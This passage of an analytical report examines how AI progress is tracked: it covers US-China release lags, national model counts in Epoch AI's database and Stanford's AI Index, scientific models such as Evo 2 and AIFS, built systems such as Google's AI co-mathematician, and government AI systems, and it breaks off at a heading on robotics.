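Suppose an American company releases a model on 1 March and a Chinese company releases an equally good one on 1 July. The public gap is four months. To find the gap between the dates when each company's staff first had a model that good, both release lags are needed:

internal gap = public gap + American release lag − Chinese release lag

| American release lag | Chinese release lag | Internal gap |
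|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3.5 months | 0 months | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 6 months | −1 month: the Chinese company had it first |

Equal lags cancel out, however long they are. The second row uses the time from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5, and the third uses the six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it. The Chinese values are all invented.

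The formula uses the American lag for the older model that China has just matched, so a recent change in American policy takes time to affect the gap in months. UK AISI reports that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. The restrictions on Mythos Preview can't have caused this narrowing, because the American models in that comparison all came out by February 2026.

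A later comparison could be misleading, though. Suppose the internal gap is always six months and American companies hold their models before release for two months longer than Chinese companies do, so the public gap is four months. If the American companies then hold their models for three more months, the public gap will eventually shrink to one month. Reporters would probably write that China had almost caught up, although developers in both countries were working at the same speed as before.

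Cloutier and colleagues consider a version of this objection. In their data, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5. Longer safety testing at American companies could make the second period look shorter than it was. They reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, if that training ended in mid-February. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that delays have grown, but it doesn't give the delays for o1-preview and Opus 4.5, the models whose lags are being compared.

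The two countries' lags may also affect each other. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of extracting abilities from American models through distillation. Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress comes from it. If distillation helps them, an American company that delays a release may also slow its Chinese rivals, because they can't distill a model they can't use. The public gap would then shrink less than the formula predicts, or not at all.

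### Unreleased models at Chinese developers

The evaluations above include neither release lags for Chinese developers nor the dates when their staff first used a model. They also include no tests of Chinese models that were available only inside their developers. This evidence therefore doesn't show how far the best internal Chinese model is ahead of the best public one. The official registry doesn't help, because it covers services for the public.

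Announcements by Alibaba and Moonshot give partial information about timing, but neither shows when the model was first used internally. The Korea Times reports that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026 and called it the most powerful model in its series. The version that SuperCLUE ranked in November seems to date from 2 September, so Alibaba had some form of the model at least several weeks before then, though this doesn't show how good the July version was. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, a delay of up to 11 days for anyone who wanted to run it themselves.

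Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the shortage slowed training, the new models didn't exist yet, and Z.ai's best internal model fell behind along with its best public one. If Z.ai had finished a model but lacked the chips to serve it to customers, the delay between finishing and releasing models was growing, and public trackers would overstate Z.ai's distance from the frontier.

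American evaluators also have less access to Chinese models than to American ones. CAISI tested Mythos Preview while it was still restricted, but it got the Chinese models it tested by downloading their weights from a public website. It can't use that method to get models whose weights are private.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that evaluations consistently put Chinese models months behind, but that many people fear China has a secret advantage. Public tests can't rule out a strong hidden model, but the formula estimates how long a company would have had to hide it. If the public gap is seven months and the American release lag is three, a Chinese developer would need a release lag of ten months to match the American frontier, which is longer than OpenAI held GPT-4. A shorter lag would be enough only if the hidden model were a much bigger step than the company's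 earlier releases.

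## Developers in the Gulf, South Korea, Japan, India and Russia

Epoch AI searched English sources and non-English media to compile its list of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but focused on Chinese material. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which turns the list into national totals, repeats a warning that Epoch may have missed secretive models. Developers who publish mainly in Korean, Japanese, Arabic, Hindi or Russian may be even easier to miss than Chinese ones.

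By 19 August 2026, twenty countries and territories had at least one model on the list. They included the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan and Russia, but not India.

### Developers and national programmes

Governments support most of the leading developers in these countries. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) belongs to Abu Dhabi's government research council. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, works with the technology group G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the Russian state controls Sber, a bank that also develops AI. Yandex, Russia's main search company, is privately owned.

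India funds BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and has given the start-up Sarvam subsidised access to chips. Japan's economy ministry pays for computing power through its GENIAC programme, and a national research institute runs the LLM-jp project. South Korea's government supports several teams in a contest, the Proprietary AI Foundation Model Project, and eliminates some at each stage. ZDNet Korea's *스탠퍼드, 韓 '주목 AI' 5→8개 정정…독파모 모델 대거 포함* (2026) describes government help with chips, data and the cost of recruiting researchers from abroad.

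The table gives one large model for each developer, and several developers have probably released newer ones since. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail or listing, so it doesn't mean the model is absent from the tracker.

| Country | Developer | Model | Parameters | Weights | Epoch's database | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | TII | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | Open | Country on the large-scale list | – |
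| UAE | MBZUAI and G42 | K2 Think, September 2025 | 32 billion | Open | Country on the large-scale list | – |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | ALLaM 34B, August 2025 | 34 billion | Closed | Country on the large-scale list | – |
| South Korea | LG AI Research | K-EXAONE, December 2025 | 236 billion | Open | Notable | – |
| South Korea | SK Telecom | A.X K1, December 2025 | 519 billion | Open | Notable | – |
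| South Korea | Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, December 2025 | 32 billion | Open | Notable | – |
| South Korea | Upstage | Solar Open 100B, December 2025 | About 100 billion | Open | Notable | 58 for the older Solar Pro 2 |
| South Korea | Motif Technologies | Motif 3, 2026 | – | Open | Notable | Probably 47 |
| Japan | Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B, October 2024 | 100 billion | Open, non-commercial | Country on the large-scale list | – |
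| Japan | NTT | tsuzumi 2, October 2025 | 30 billion | Closed | Country on the large-scale list | – |
| Japan | Sakana AI | EvoLLM-JP, March 2024 | 7 billion | Open, non-commercial | Country on the large-scale list | – |
| Japan | LLM-jp | LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | 172 billion | Open | Country on the large-scale list | – |
| India | Sarvam | Sarvam 105B, February 2026 | 105 billion | Open | Country not on the large-scale list | – |
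| India | BharatGen | Param2, February 2026 | 17 billion | Open | Country not on the large-scale list | – |
| Russia | Sber | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, November 2025 | 702 billion | Open | Country on the large-scale list | – |
| Russia | Yandex | YandexGPT 5 Pro, February 2025 | Undisclosed | Closed | Country on the large-scale list | – |

ECI scores for these models are also unconfirmed, but none has set a record. GPT-4 still held the record when Falcon 180B came out, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set all thirteen records since September 2024.

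South Korea is the only one of the six countries with confirmed notable models from 2026. 김 (2026), in *독파모 4개 팀 모두 해냈다…美 에포크AI '주목할 모델' 선정*, reported on 11 August that Epoch had listed new models from LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif as notable. According to the article, only the United States, China and South Korea had produced notable models that year, and France, where Mistral is based, had none.

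### Why trackers miss these models

Epoch's tests for notability favour well-known models, but a record on a well-established non-English benchmark, such as one in Arabic or Korean, can count. Specialised models can also qualify. The notable list includes LG's EXAONE Path 2.0, which analyses images of diseased tissue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*.

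The cost test becomes harder to pass over time because its threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $200 million, the threshold would be 1% of that, or $2 million, and a $3 million Japanese model would pass. If an American company then spent $500 million on one model, the threshold would rise to $5 million and another $3 million Japanese model would fail. A country's count could therefore fall even if its developers spent the same amount every year.

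The user test should help companies with a large home market, such as Yandex, whose assistant Alice has far more than a million users. But to apply the test, Epoch must know which model a product runs on and how many people use it, and that information may exist only in Russian.

News articles also give the same model different names, so someone who searched a database for one of them could easily conclude that a listed model was missing, or add it a second time. The Korean game company NC AI calls its large model VAETKI, or 배키 in Korean. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) spells it "BAEKI", while DigitalToday (2026) calls it "VARCO", the name of an older model from the same group. Both articles also write "Sync" instead of "Think" in the name of Naver's model.

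장 (2026) writes in *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준* that some Korean companies publish technical reports, benchmark scores or a public interface and others don't, so foreign organisations find it hard to get a full picture. Samsung built its Gauss models largely for its own staff and products. NTT sells tsuzumi 2 to businesses, which can run it on their own machines. An outside tester can't simply open an account and run a benchmark on models like these.

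Sanctions make testing even harder in Russia. The United States has blocked dealings with Sber since April 2022, so an American evaluator can't ordinarily pay for access to its models. Sber has published the weights of GigaChat 3, which an evaluator could run without paying Sber, but this would take enough hardware for 702 billion parameters, and the evaluator's lawyers might still object. Evaluators can't run Yandex's closed models on their own hardware.

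### South Korea's objection to the AI Index

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), takes its count of notable models by country from Epoch's database. HAI first clashed with the South Korean government over the 2024 edition, which listed 109 foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for the United States, 20 for China, 8 for the United Kingdom, 4 for the UAE and none for South Korea. 장 reports that the science ministry objected through the South Korean consulate in San Francisco and named five Korean developers with their own models, including Naver, LG and Samsung.

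The 2026 dispute was over how many notable models South Korea released in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), in the chapter's original version, listed five, based on a copy of Epoch's database from 12 February. When HAI published the report on 13 April, the ministry welcomed the result, and The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reported its announcement that the country had come third. The ministry and ZDNet Korea then asked HAI to check for omissions. On 23 April HAI confirmed that the number should be eight.

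The report gave a total without naming all the models it counted, which caused a second argument. Readers could identify four from LG but had to guess the fifth. Upstage's chief executive wrote on Facebook that his company's Solar had contributed to the country's third place. HAI later told ZDNet Korea that the fifth model was Naver's, according to *스탠퍼드가 처음 선정한 '주목할 AI' 5개…"LG·네이버만 있었다"* (2026). Solar Open 100B was one of the three models added later, along with SK Telecom's A.X K1 and NC AI's VAETKI.

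All three came from the national programme, but so did Naver's model and LG's K-EXAONE, which were in the original count, so the programme doesn't explain why Epoch's February data missed the other three. Timing is a better explanation. The five teams published their models around the end of December, only about six weeks before HAI copied the data, and Epoch says less prominent models can take months to appear.

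The correction also changed the figures for other countries. The revised edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a copy of the database from 22 April.

| Notable models from 2025 | Copy of 12 February | Copy of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Other places shown | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the national counts | 89 | 107 |
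| Models in the dataset | 95 | 102 |

The dataset grew by seven models, but the sum of the national counts grew by 18, and the American count alone grew by nine. Unless Epoch also removed some models, it must have changed the countries of models already in the database. In February, at least six of the 95 models were not counted under any of the places shown. They may have come from other countries or had an empty country field.

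장 writes that the correction damaged the AI Index's credibility, while HAI attributes the correction to routine database updates. The figures support HAI's explanation, since the American and Chinese counts changed too. South Korea still had more reason to complain, because its count rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the United States and 17% for China, although the Korean increase was only three models. HAI could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the names and warning that the counts for recent months were provisional.

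On 30 June the ministry opened an AI policy centre so that it would no longer have to wait for mistakes and then ask for corrections. The centre will collect data on Korean models and supply it to organisations such as HAI. This should make the Korean count more accurate, but it could make international comparisons less fair. If South Korea sends Epoch a complete list every month and India sends nothing, part of the difference between their totals will be due to officials' reporting. Epoch accepts reports of missing models by email, so other governments could report theirs too.

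### Which country gets the credit

HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there. A model by researchers in Seoul, Singapore and California would count once for each of the three countries. At least five of the credits in the April figures are duplicates of this kind, which is how the figures can add up to 107 with only 102 models.

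Epoch AI instead records the countries of the organisations that developed the model, and uses the label "Multinational" for an organisation associated with several countries. The two rules can give different results. For example, Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many researchers in London, but the AI Index credits the United Kingdom with only one notable model from 2025, compared with Google's 14. The British count would presumably have been much higher if HAI had applied its author rule literally, so in practice the AI Index probably follows Epoch's labels for organisations.

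Another option is to divide the credit, so that the model from Seoul, Singapore and California adds a third to each country's count. The national counts would then add up to the number of models. But equal shares would also be misleading if one institution did nearly all the work.

Models built on another country's model are harder to assign to one country. MBZUAI and G42 built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from Qwen weights. Under Epoch's rule, a model belongs to its developer's country, so K2 Think is Emirati and YandexGPT 5 Pro is Russian. Epoch's database has a separate field for the base model, which Epoch has filled in for 709 of its 3,731 models. A national total calculated without this field counts an adapted model the same as one trained from scratch.

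Training compute can exaggerate the adapting country's contribution even more. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer in Abu Dhabi who trained it on another billion tokens would use about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the total. Epoch counts both pretraining and fine-tuning as training compute, so the adapted model's total would be about 35 times the large-scale threshold, even though the extra training alone would reach only 0.2% of it.

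Epoch also has a field for fine-tuning compute, but only 260 models have a value there. For at least 449 of the 709 adapted models (63%), an analyst would need to make a new estimate to separate the local contribution from the original developer's.

The South Korean government applies a stricter rule in its own programme. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud because the company's model used an image-processing component with weights from Qwen. In April, HAI still confirmed the same model as one of South Korea's eight. Both decisions are defensible because the government wanted to know whether the country could build a model without foreign parts, while Epoch's field records only who developed the finished product.

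The most useful solution for a tracker would be to publish two national counts, one of all models and one that excludes those built on a foreign base model. The difference would show how much a country depends on foreign weights. Naver's case would still be difficult to classify, because importing a single component isn't the same as importing a whole base model.

### How close these models have come to the frontier

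Falcon 180B probably came closest in influence, if not in ability. It was the largest open-weight model when TII released it in September 2023, and it topped a popular leaderboard for such models. TII placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A tracker that omitted it would still have had the correct overall record, but might have made open-weight models look further behind than they were.

In July 2025 Upstage's Solar Pro 2 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranked 12th among all models, according to The Asia Business Daily. That was impressive for a start-up with a fairly small model, but xAI's Grok 4 led with 73, and the 15-point gap was far too large for Solar Pro 2's absence to affect the record.

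The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that Motif 3, a more recent candidate, scored 47 points on a global benchmark, the highest of any model in the South Korean contest. The government still ranked it last in its evaluation and eliminated it in August. Motif filed an objection and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores and criteria.

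The benchmark was probably the Artificial Analysis index, because the company had to answer questions about the case. *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (장, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis revised its index in early September and that its co-founder George Cameron denied that Motif's elimination was related to the change. The revision makes the score hard to interpret. The leading Chinese model also scored 47 in late November, but on the revised index, so the matching scores don't show that Motif 3 was equally good.

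The government's assessment of Motif 3 and the benchmark result may both have been right, since the contest had its own criteria. Sha Sajadieh, who runs the AI Index, thinks expert evaluations should cover safety, users' preferences and practical usefulness as well as technical performance. In *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (김, 2026), she also says Korean models had not yet reached the top of the global benchmarks the AI Index follows. She recommends that South Korea develop specialised models for fields such as manufacturing, defence and science instead of competing with the United States and China on very large general-purpose models.

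If the country takes that advice, general indices such as the ECI will capture less of what its developers achieve.

### Effects on national counts and estimates of spread

South Korea's third place in the AI Index is fairly secure. In the April data it has eight models, while Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom have one each. The chart covers only selected places, but HAI would presumably have included any other country with two or more. Japan or India would need eight notable models that no one has credited to it to tie with South Korea, or seven if it already has one that the chart leaves out.

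The positions below third place are much less secure. If Epoch missed two Indian models from 2025, adding them would put India alone in fourth place. The previous year's ranking was just as insecure. South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Israel each had one model from 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*, so a single omission could have removed any of them.

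How a government spends its money can also change the count. Five of South Korea's eight models came from five teams in the same programme. If the government had instead had the five teams build one larger model together, the country might have had four notable models instead of eight, even if the larger model was better than any of the five. Counts also don't measure quality. LG and DeepSeek each had four notable models in 2025, but that doesn't make LG's models as capable as DeepSeek's.

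Researchers sometimes measure how fast AI capability spreads by counting the countries that have passed a fixed compute threshold. Twenty countries and territories have passed 10^23 FLOP, a low threshold that Our World in Data equates with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Falcon 180B exceeded it by a factor of nearly 40 in 2023. The count therefore shows that large-scale training has spread widely, but not that all twenty can build a frontier model. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) finds that advanced model development is still concentrated in a few countries, although more governments are pursuing their own AI strategies.

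India is an example of how a missing model can make this spread look slower than it is. Sarvam reported that it trained its 105-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens and that the model uses about 10 billion parameters for each token. The usual formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the threshold and more than twice the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. Epoch may have missed the model or put it in a separate table for models whose compute it can't confirm.

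GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and Sarvam announced its model in February 2026, so India reached that level of compute at most five years and nine months later. Someone who relied on the August list would think India still hadn't done so after six years and three months. They would already be overestimating the delay by six months, and the error would grow until India appeared on the list.

Adapted models cause the opposite error, making the ability to train advanced models from scratch seem to spread much faster than it does. A country can appear on the list soon after a strong open-weight model comes out, because its developers need only a little extra training to produce a model with a huge compute figure. Counting adapted models is still reasonable in a study of who can use advanced AI, since they are available in that country.

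## Scientific and government systems

The national counts consist mostly of general-purpose language models, which trackers handle best. Three other kinds of system are harder to track. Scientific models learn from the data of one field, such as genomes or weather records. Built systems call an existing general model many times and combine its answers. Government systems are run by public bodies, or by companies on their behalf, often on closed networks.

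These systems are missing from general indices for different reasons. Scientific models, like most robot controllers, can't be run on the tests the indices use. Built systems have usually been run on too few of those tests, and outsiders often can't get access to government systems.

### A DNA model and a weather model

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released a DNA model called Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter of a genome. Biologists can use it to judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the normal and mutated sequences. A mutation that makes the sequence much less probable is more likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes and few of them appear in the training data.

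Researchers test the model on mutations whose effects are already known. The Arc Institute reported that the model was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into daily operation in the same month. AIFS runs alongside a traditional model that solves the equations of physics. AIFS was trained on decades of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to compute the next six hours, and so on for up to 15 days. ECMWF evaluates AIFS by comparing its forecasts with the real weather and measuring the average error, for example in temperature at a given height five days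 ahead. ECMWF reported that AIFS beat the physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures.

### Why these scores can't go on the ECI

The ECI has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. None of the benchmarks tests the prediction of DNA, proteins or weather. Evo 2 outputs DNA letters and AIFS outputs maps of the atmosphere, so neither can answer a question from GPQA Diamond or fix a bug in SWE-bench.

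The units are a smaller obstacle. Epoch needs scores between 0 and 1, and it already rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It could convert a model's temperature error into a similar score by comparing it with the error of a simple forecast.

Adding genome tests to the index wouldn't place genome models on Epoch AI's scale if only genome models took them, because no shared results would link them to the other models. An analyst could add 100 points to every genome model's capability and every genome test's difficulty, moving Evo 2 from 50 to 150, for example, and the data would fit equally well. Expected scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty.

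General models could link genome models to the index by taking the genome tests too, but a single scale would then be hard to justify. Epoch AI justifies the index by showing that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means every test ranks the models in the same order. It was still 0.68 between tests from different categories. Evo 2 might score near the top on genome tests and zero on everything else, and an average of the two would be useless.

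### How well the database covers science

A catalogue can list a model without comparing it to others. Epoch AI includes scientific models among its notable ones. It counts GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, as state of the art because of a comparison on a weather database, although no standalone benchmark existed.

Epoch thinks it probably covers specialised fields less well. Its June 2026 count has about 700 models since 2010 outside language and vision, across biology, weather, materials, audio, games, robots and all other fields. No one has published a figure for how many are missing.

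A chart of large-scale training runs would include the DNA model Evo 2 but omit GraphCast, a weather model that was among the best in the world. By the usual formula, training Evo 2 took about 6 × 40 billion parameters × 9.3 trillion tokens, or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the large-scale threshold. GraphCast has only 37 million parameters and trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

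### Google's AI co-mathematician

A system built around AI models can take the same tests as a general model and often does better. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that uses standard Gemini models with no special training. A coordinating agent splits a problem into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, while reviewers look for mistakes and send faulty work back.

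In May 2026 the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a research-level mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and Google's developers didn't see them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general model the system mainly relies on, scored 19% on its own. The system solved three problems that no earlier entrant had solved, but failed two that others had solved.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model in the standard test can use at most a million tokens, and each piece of code it runs must finish in 30 seconds. The co-mathematician was less restricted, with up to 48 hours per problem, its own tools and no token limit.

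More attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. GPT-5.4 Pro set the previous record of 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch also ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten times and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right, which again gave 38%. OpenAI, unlike Google, had access to 28 of the 48 problems, but this doesn't seem to have helped, because GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those than on the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

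A review of the benchmark flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* published three days after the date Epoch gives for the co-mathematician. The corrected version came out on 12 June with seven fewer Tier 4 problems. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the blogger abvx puts the co-mathematician at about 75.6% on the corrected leaderboard, which would be 31 of 41 private problems, and GPT-5.5 at about 72.5%.

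If those figures are right, the correction removed most of the co-mathematician's lead over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the co-mathematician's result. A gap of three percentage points is about one problem. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 even closer, at about 75%.

It also reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version under Epoch's standard conditions. Anthropic released that model on 9 June, so a single model clearly surpassed the co-mathematician system after 32 days. Fable 5 presumably existed inside Anthropic in some form by early May, in which case the co-mathematician may never have been ahead of the best unreleased models.

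### Johan Land's solver for ARC-AGI-2

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one independent researcher built over several months, using AI tools to help write the code. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

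Land's program asks general models for up to 29 separate solutions, which they produce by reasoning in text, working from images or writing code. It stops early if the first answers agree. Three language models then read all the reasoning together and act as judges. Each gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the program submits the two answers with the most points, since the test allows two guesses.

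The judges matter because on the hardest puzzles the most common answer is often wrong. On the public puzzles, they got seven more right than a majority vote would have, and accounted for 13% of the total cost. Land also found that asking models to keep revising an answer made results worse, because the solutions became too similar. By contrast, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the "refinement loop", a cycle of attempts and feedback on each puzzle, the defining theme of the year.

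ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified Land's score of 72.9% on its unpublished puzzles, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model listed at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%.

Single models passed this record even faster than they passed the co-mathematician's. Land's paper is dated 3 February 2026, and on 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a verified score of 77.1%. Google had reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think a week earlier, but that result is harder to classify. Google sells Deep Think as a mode of its model, yet it explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering, much as a built system does.

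| | AI co-mathematician | Land's solver |
|---|---|---|
| Test | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Built system's score | 48% (about 75.6% after correction) | 72.9% |
| Single model for comparison | 19%, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Single model that later passed it | Claude Fable 5, 88% after correction | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% |
| Wait | 32 days | 16 days |

### Which trackers counted the built systems

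The co-mathematician appeared on Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tier 4, and Land's solver appeared on ARC Prize's leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Neither could get an ECI score, because Epoch AI requires at least four results. The co-mathematician has one public result and Land's solver has two, including its 94.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1. METR's chart covers only individual models that METR tests with its own software, so neither system can appear on it.

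It is unclear whether either system qualifies for Epoch's main database. Its rules require a model to have been trained, and neither Google nor Land trained a new one. On a strict reading, both systems are only new ways of using models already in the database.

ARC Prize has the clearest solution, which is to keep the categories apart. In its results for 2025, it named Claude Opus 4.5 the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and reported the best refinement system separately. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists further systems built by outsiders. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Land's solver would have cost about $4,700 for 120 puzzles, but a version with three times as many attempts could have exceeded that limit.

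First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, admitted only publicly available models. Scientific American reports that this left four entrants: ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups. The rule would have excluded Google's co-mathematician while Google restricted its release.

### What is public about government systems

Most publicly known government AI systems are commercial models run in secure settings. In May 2024 Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, a version for US agencies, in January 2025. Anthropic followed in June with Claude Gov for national security customers, which it said refused less often when working with classified material. That summer the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December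 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini.

The American national laboratories use commercial models too. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the laboratories' computers and data and use them to train scientific models.

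Less is public about China's systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ScienceOne (磐石), a set of models for research, in July 2025. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's Llama, and in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

Some public bodies are open about their AI systems. ECMWF has published the weights of AIFS, and in September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

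### What can be inferred about classified work

None of these facts shows that a government has a model better than the best commercial ones. The GPT-4 case suggests the opposite, because American intelligence agencies got the model on their closed network almost 14 months after the public did. Security approval takes time, so government versions can easily be older than commercial ones, and in that case leaving them out would not affect the record.

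Secret adaptations of known models are very likely, because fine-tuning an open-weight model takes little computing power and intelligence agencies have data they can't share with a company. An adapted model could be much better than the public version at reading intercepted messages or planning logistics, and about the same at everything else.

A secret model trained from scratch is less plausible the larger it is. About 5,800 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in 100 days. A rich government could buy and house that many without attracting much notice. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as large, would need about 145,000 chips for the same period. A computing centre for that many chips uses as much power as a city and is visible in satellite images. The government would also need researchers whom the leading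 companies pay extremely well.

A secret government model at the 2023 frontier is therefore plausible, but one at the frontier of late 2026 is unlikely. The estimate is less reliable for China, where the state has more influence over companies and could use their data centres. It also doesn't cover a government that copies a company's unreleased model, which would already be part of that company's internal frontier.

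### Do these systems matter for forecasts of transformative AI?

Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecaster who predicts its arrival by extending a general index could give too late a date if narrower systems speed up research first. The best example is AlphaEvolve, a system built around Gemini models that propose programs, which a computer then tests and selects. Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one of the calculations in Gemini's training, cutting the total training time by 1%. No general index recorded this contribution to the next general model.

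But 1% is small, because a tool speeds up only its own part of the work. If one step takes 20% of a project's time and a scientific model makes it instantaneous, the whole project goes only 1.25 times as fast. Evo 2 can rank thousands of mutations in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test the important ones in cells and patients. AIFS is even less relevant to this argument, because better weather forecasts save lives and money but don't speed up AI research.

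The opposing argument is that forecasters can ignore narrower systems because general models soon overtake them. The two benchmark records fit this well, since they lasted 32 and 16 days. If ARC-AGI-2 is about as steep as the ARC-AGI test in Epoch's example, Land's improvement on GPT-5.2 Pro was equivalent to about 4 ECI points, or three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. A forecaster who ignored it would have been off by at most that much for about two weeks.

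Mathematicians' habits point the same way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. The co-mathematician was available to few people in those months, so most of the increase must have come from other systems, probably the general models that anyone could buy. (Authors may also have become more willing to admit using AI.)

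The overtaking argument is flawed, though, because it compares an old built system with a new model. Google designed the co-mathematician to work with standard models and could move it to a better one. Tier 4 could show little of the resulting gain, since Fable 5's score of 88% leaves only about five problems unsolved. If rebuilding a system on a newer model always adds about the same number of points, built systems raise AI capability at any given date without changing the slope of the trend, as a constant release lag would also leave the slope unchanged. The slope would change only if the added points grew or shrank with each generation of models.

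Neither record covers scientific models. Getting better at mathematics doesn't teach a language model to forecast the weather, but it may never need such specialized skills because it can run scientific models like AIFS or Evo 2 as tools. An index that tests only the language model would miss what it can do with these tools. That omission could be serious for a forecast about medicine or materials, but for a forecast of general AI it matters mainly if the combination speeds up AI research.

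A tracker could cheaply measure the effect of built systems by running one of them on each new general model and publishing the scores for the model alone and for the system. Zheng and colleagues report one such pair, 19% and 48%. A second pair from a newer model, on a test with enough unsolved problems, would begin to show whether the gain is growing.

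## Robotics

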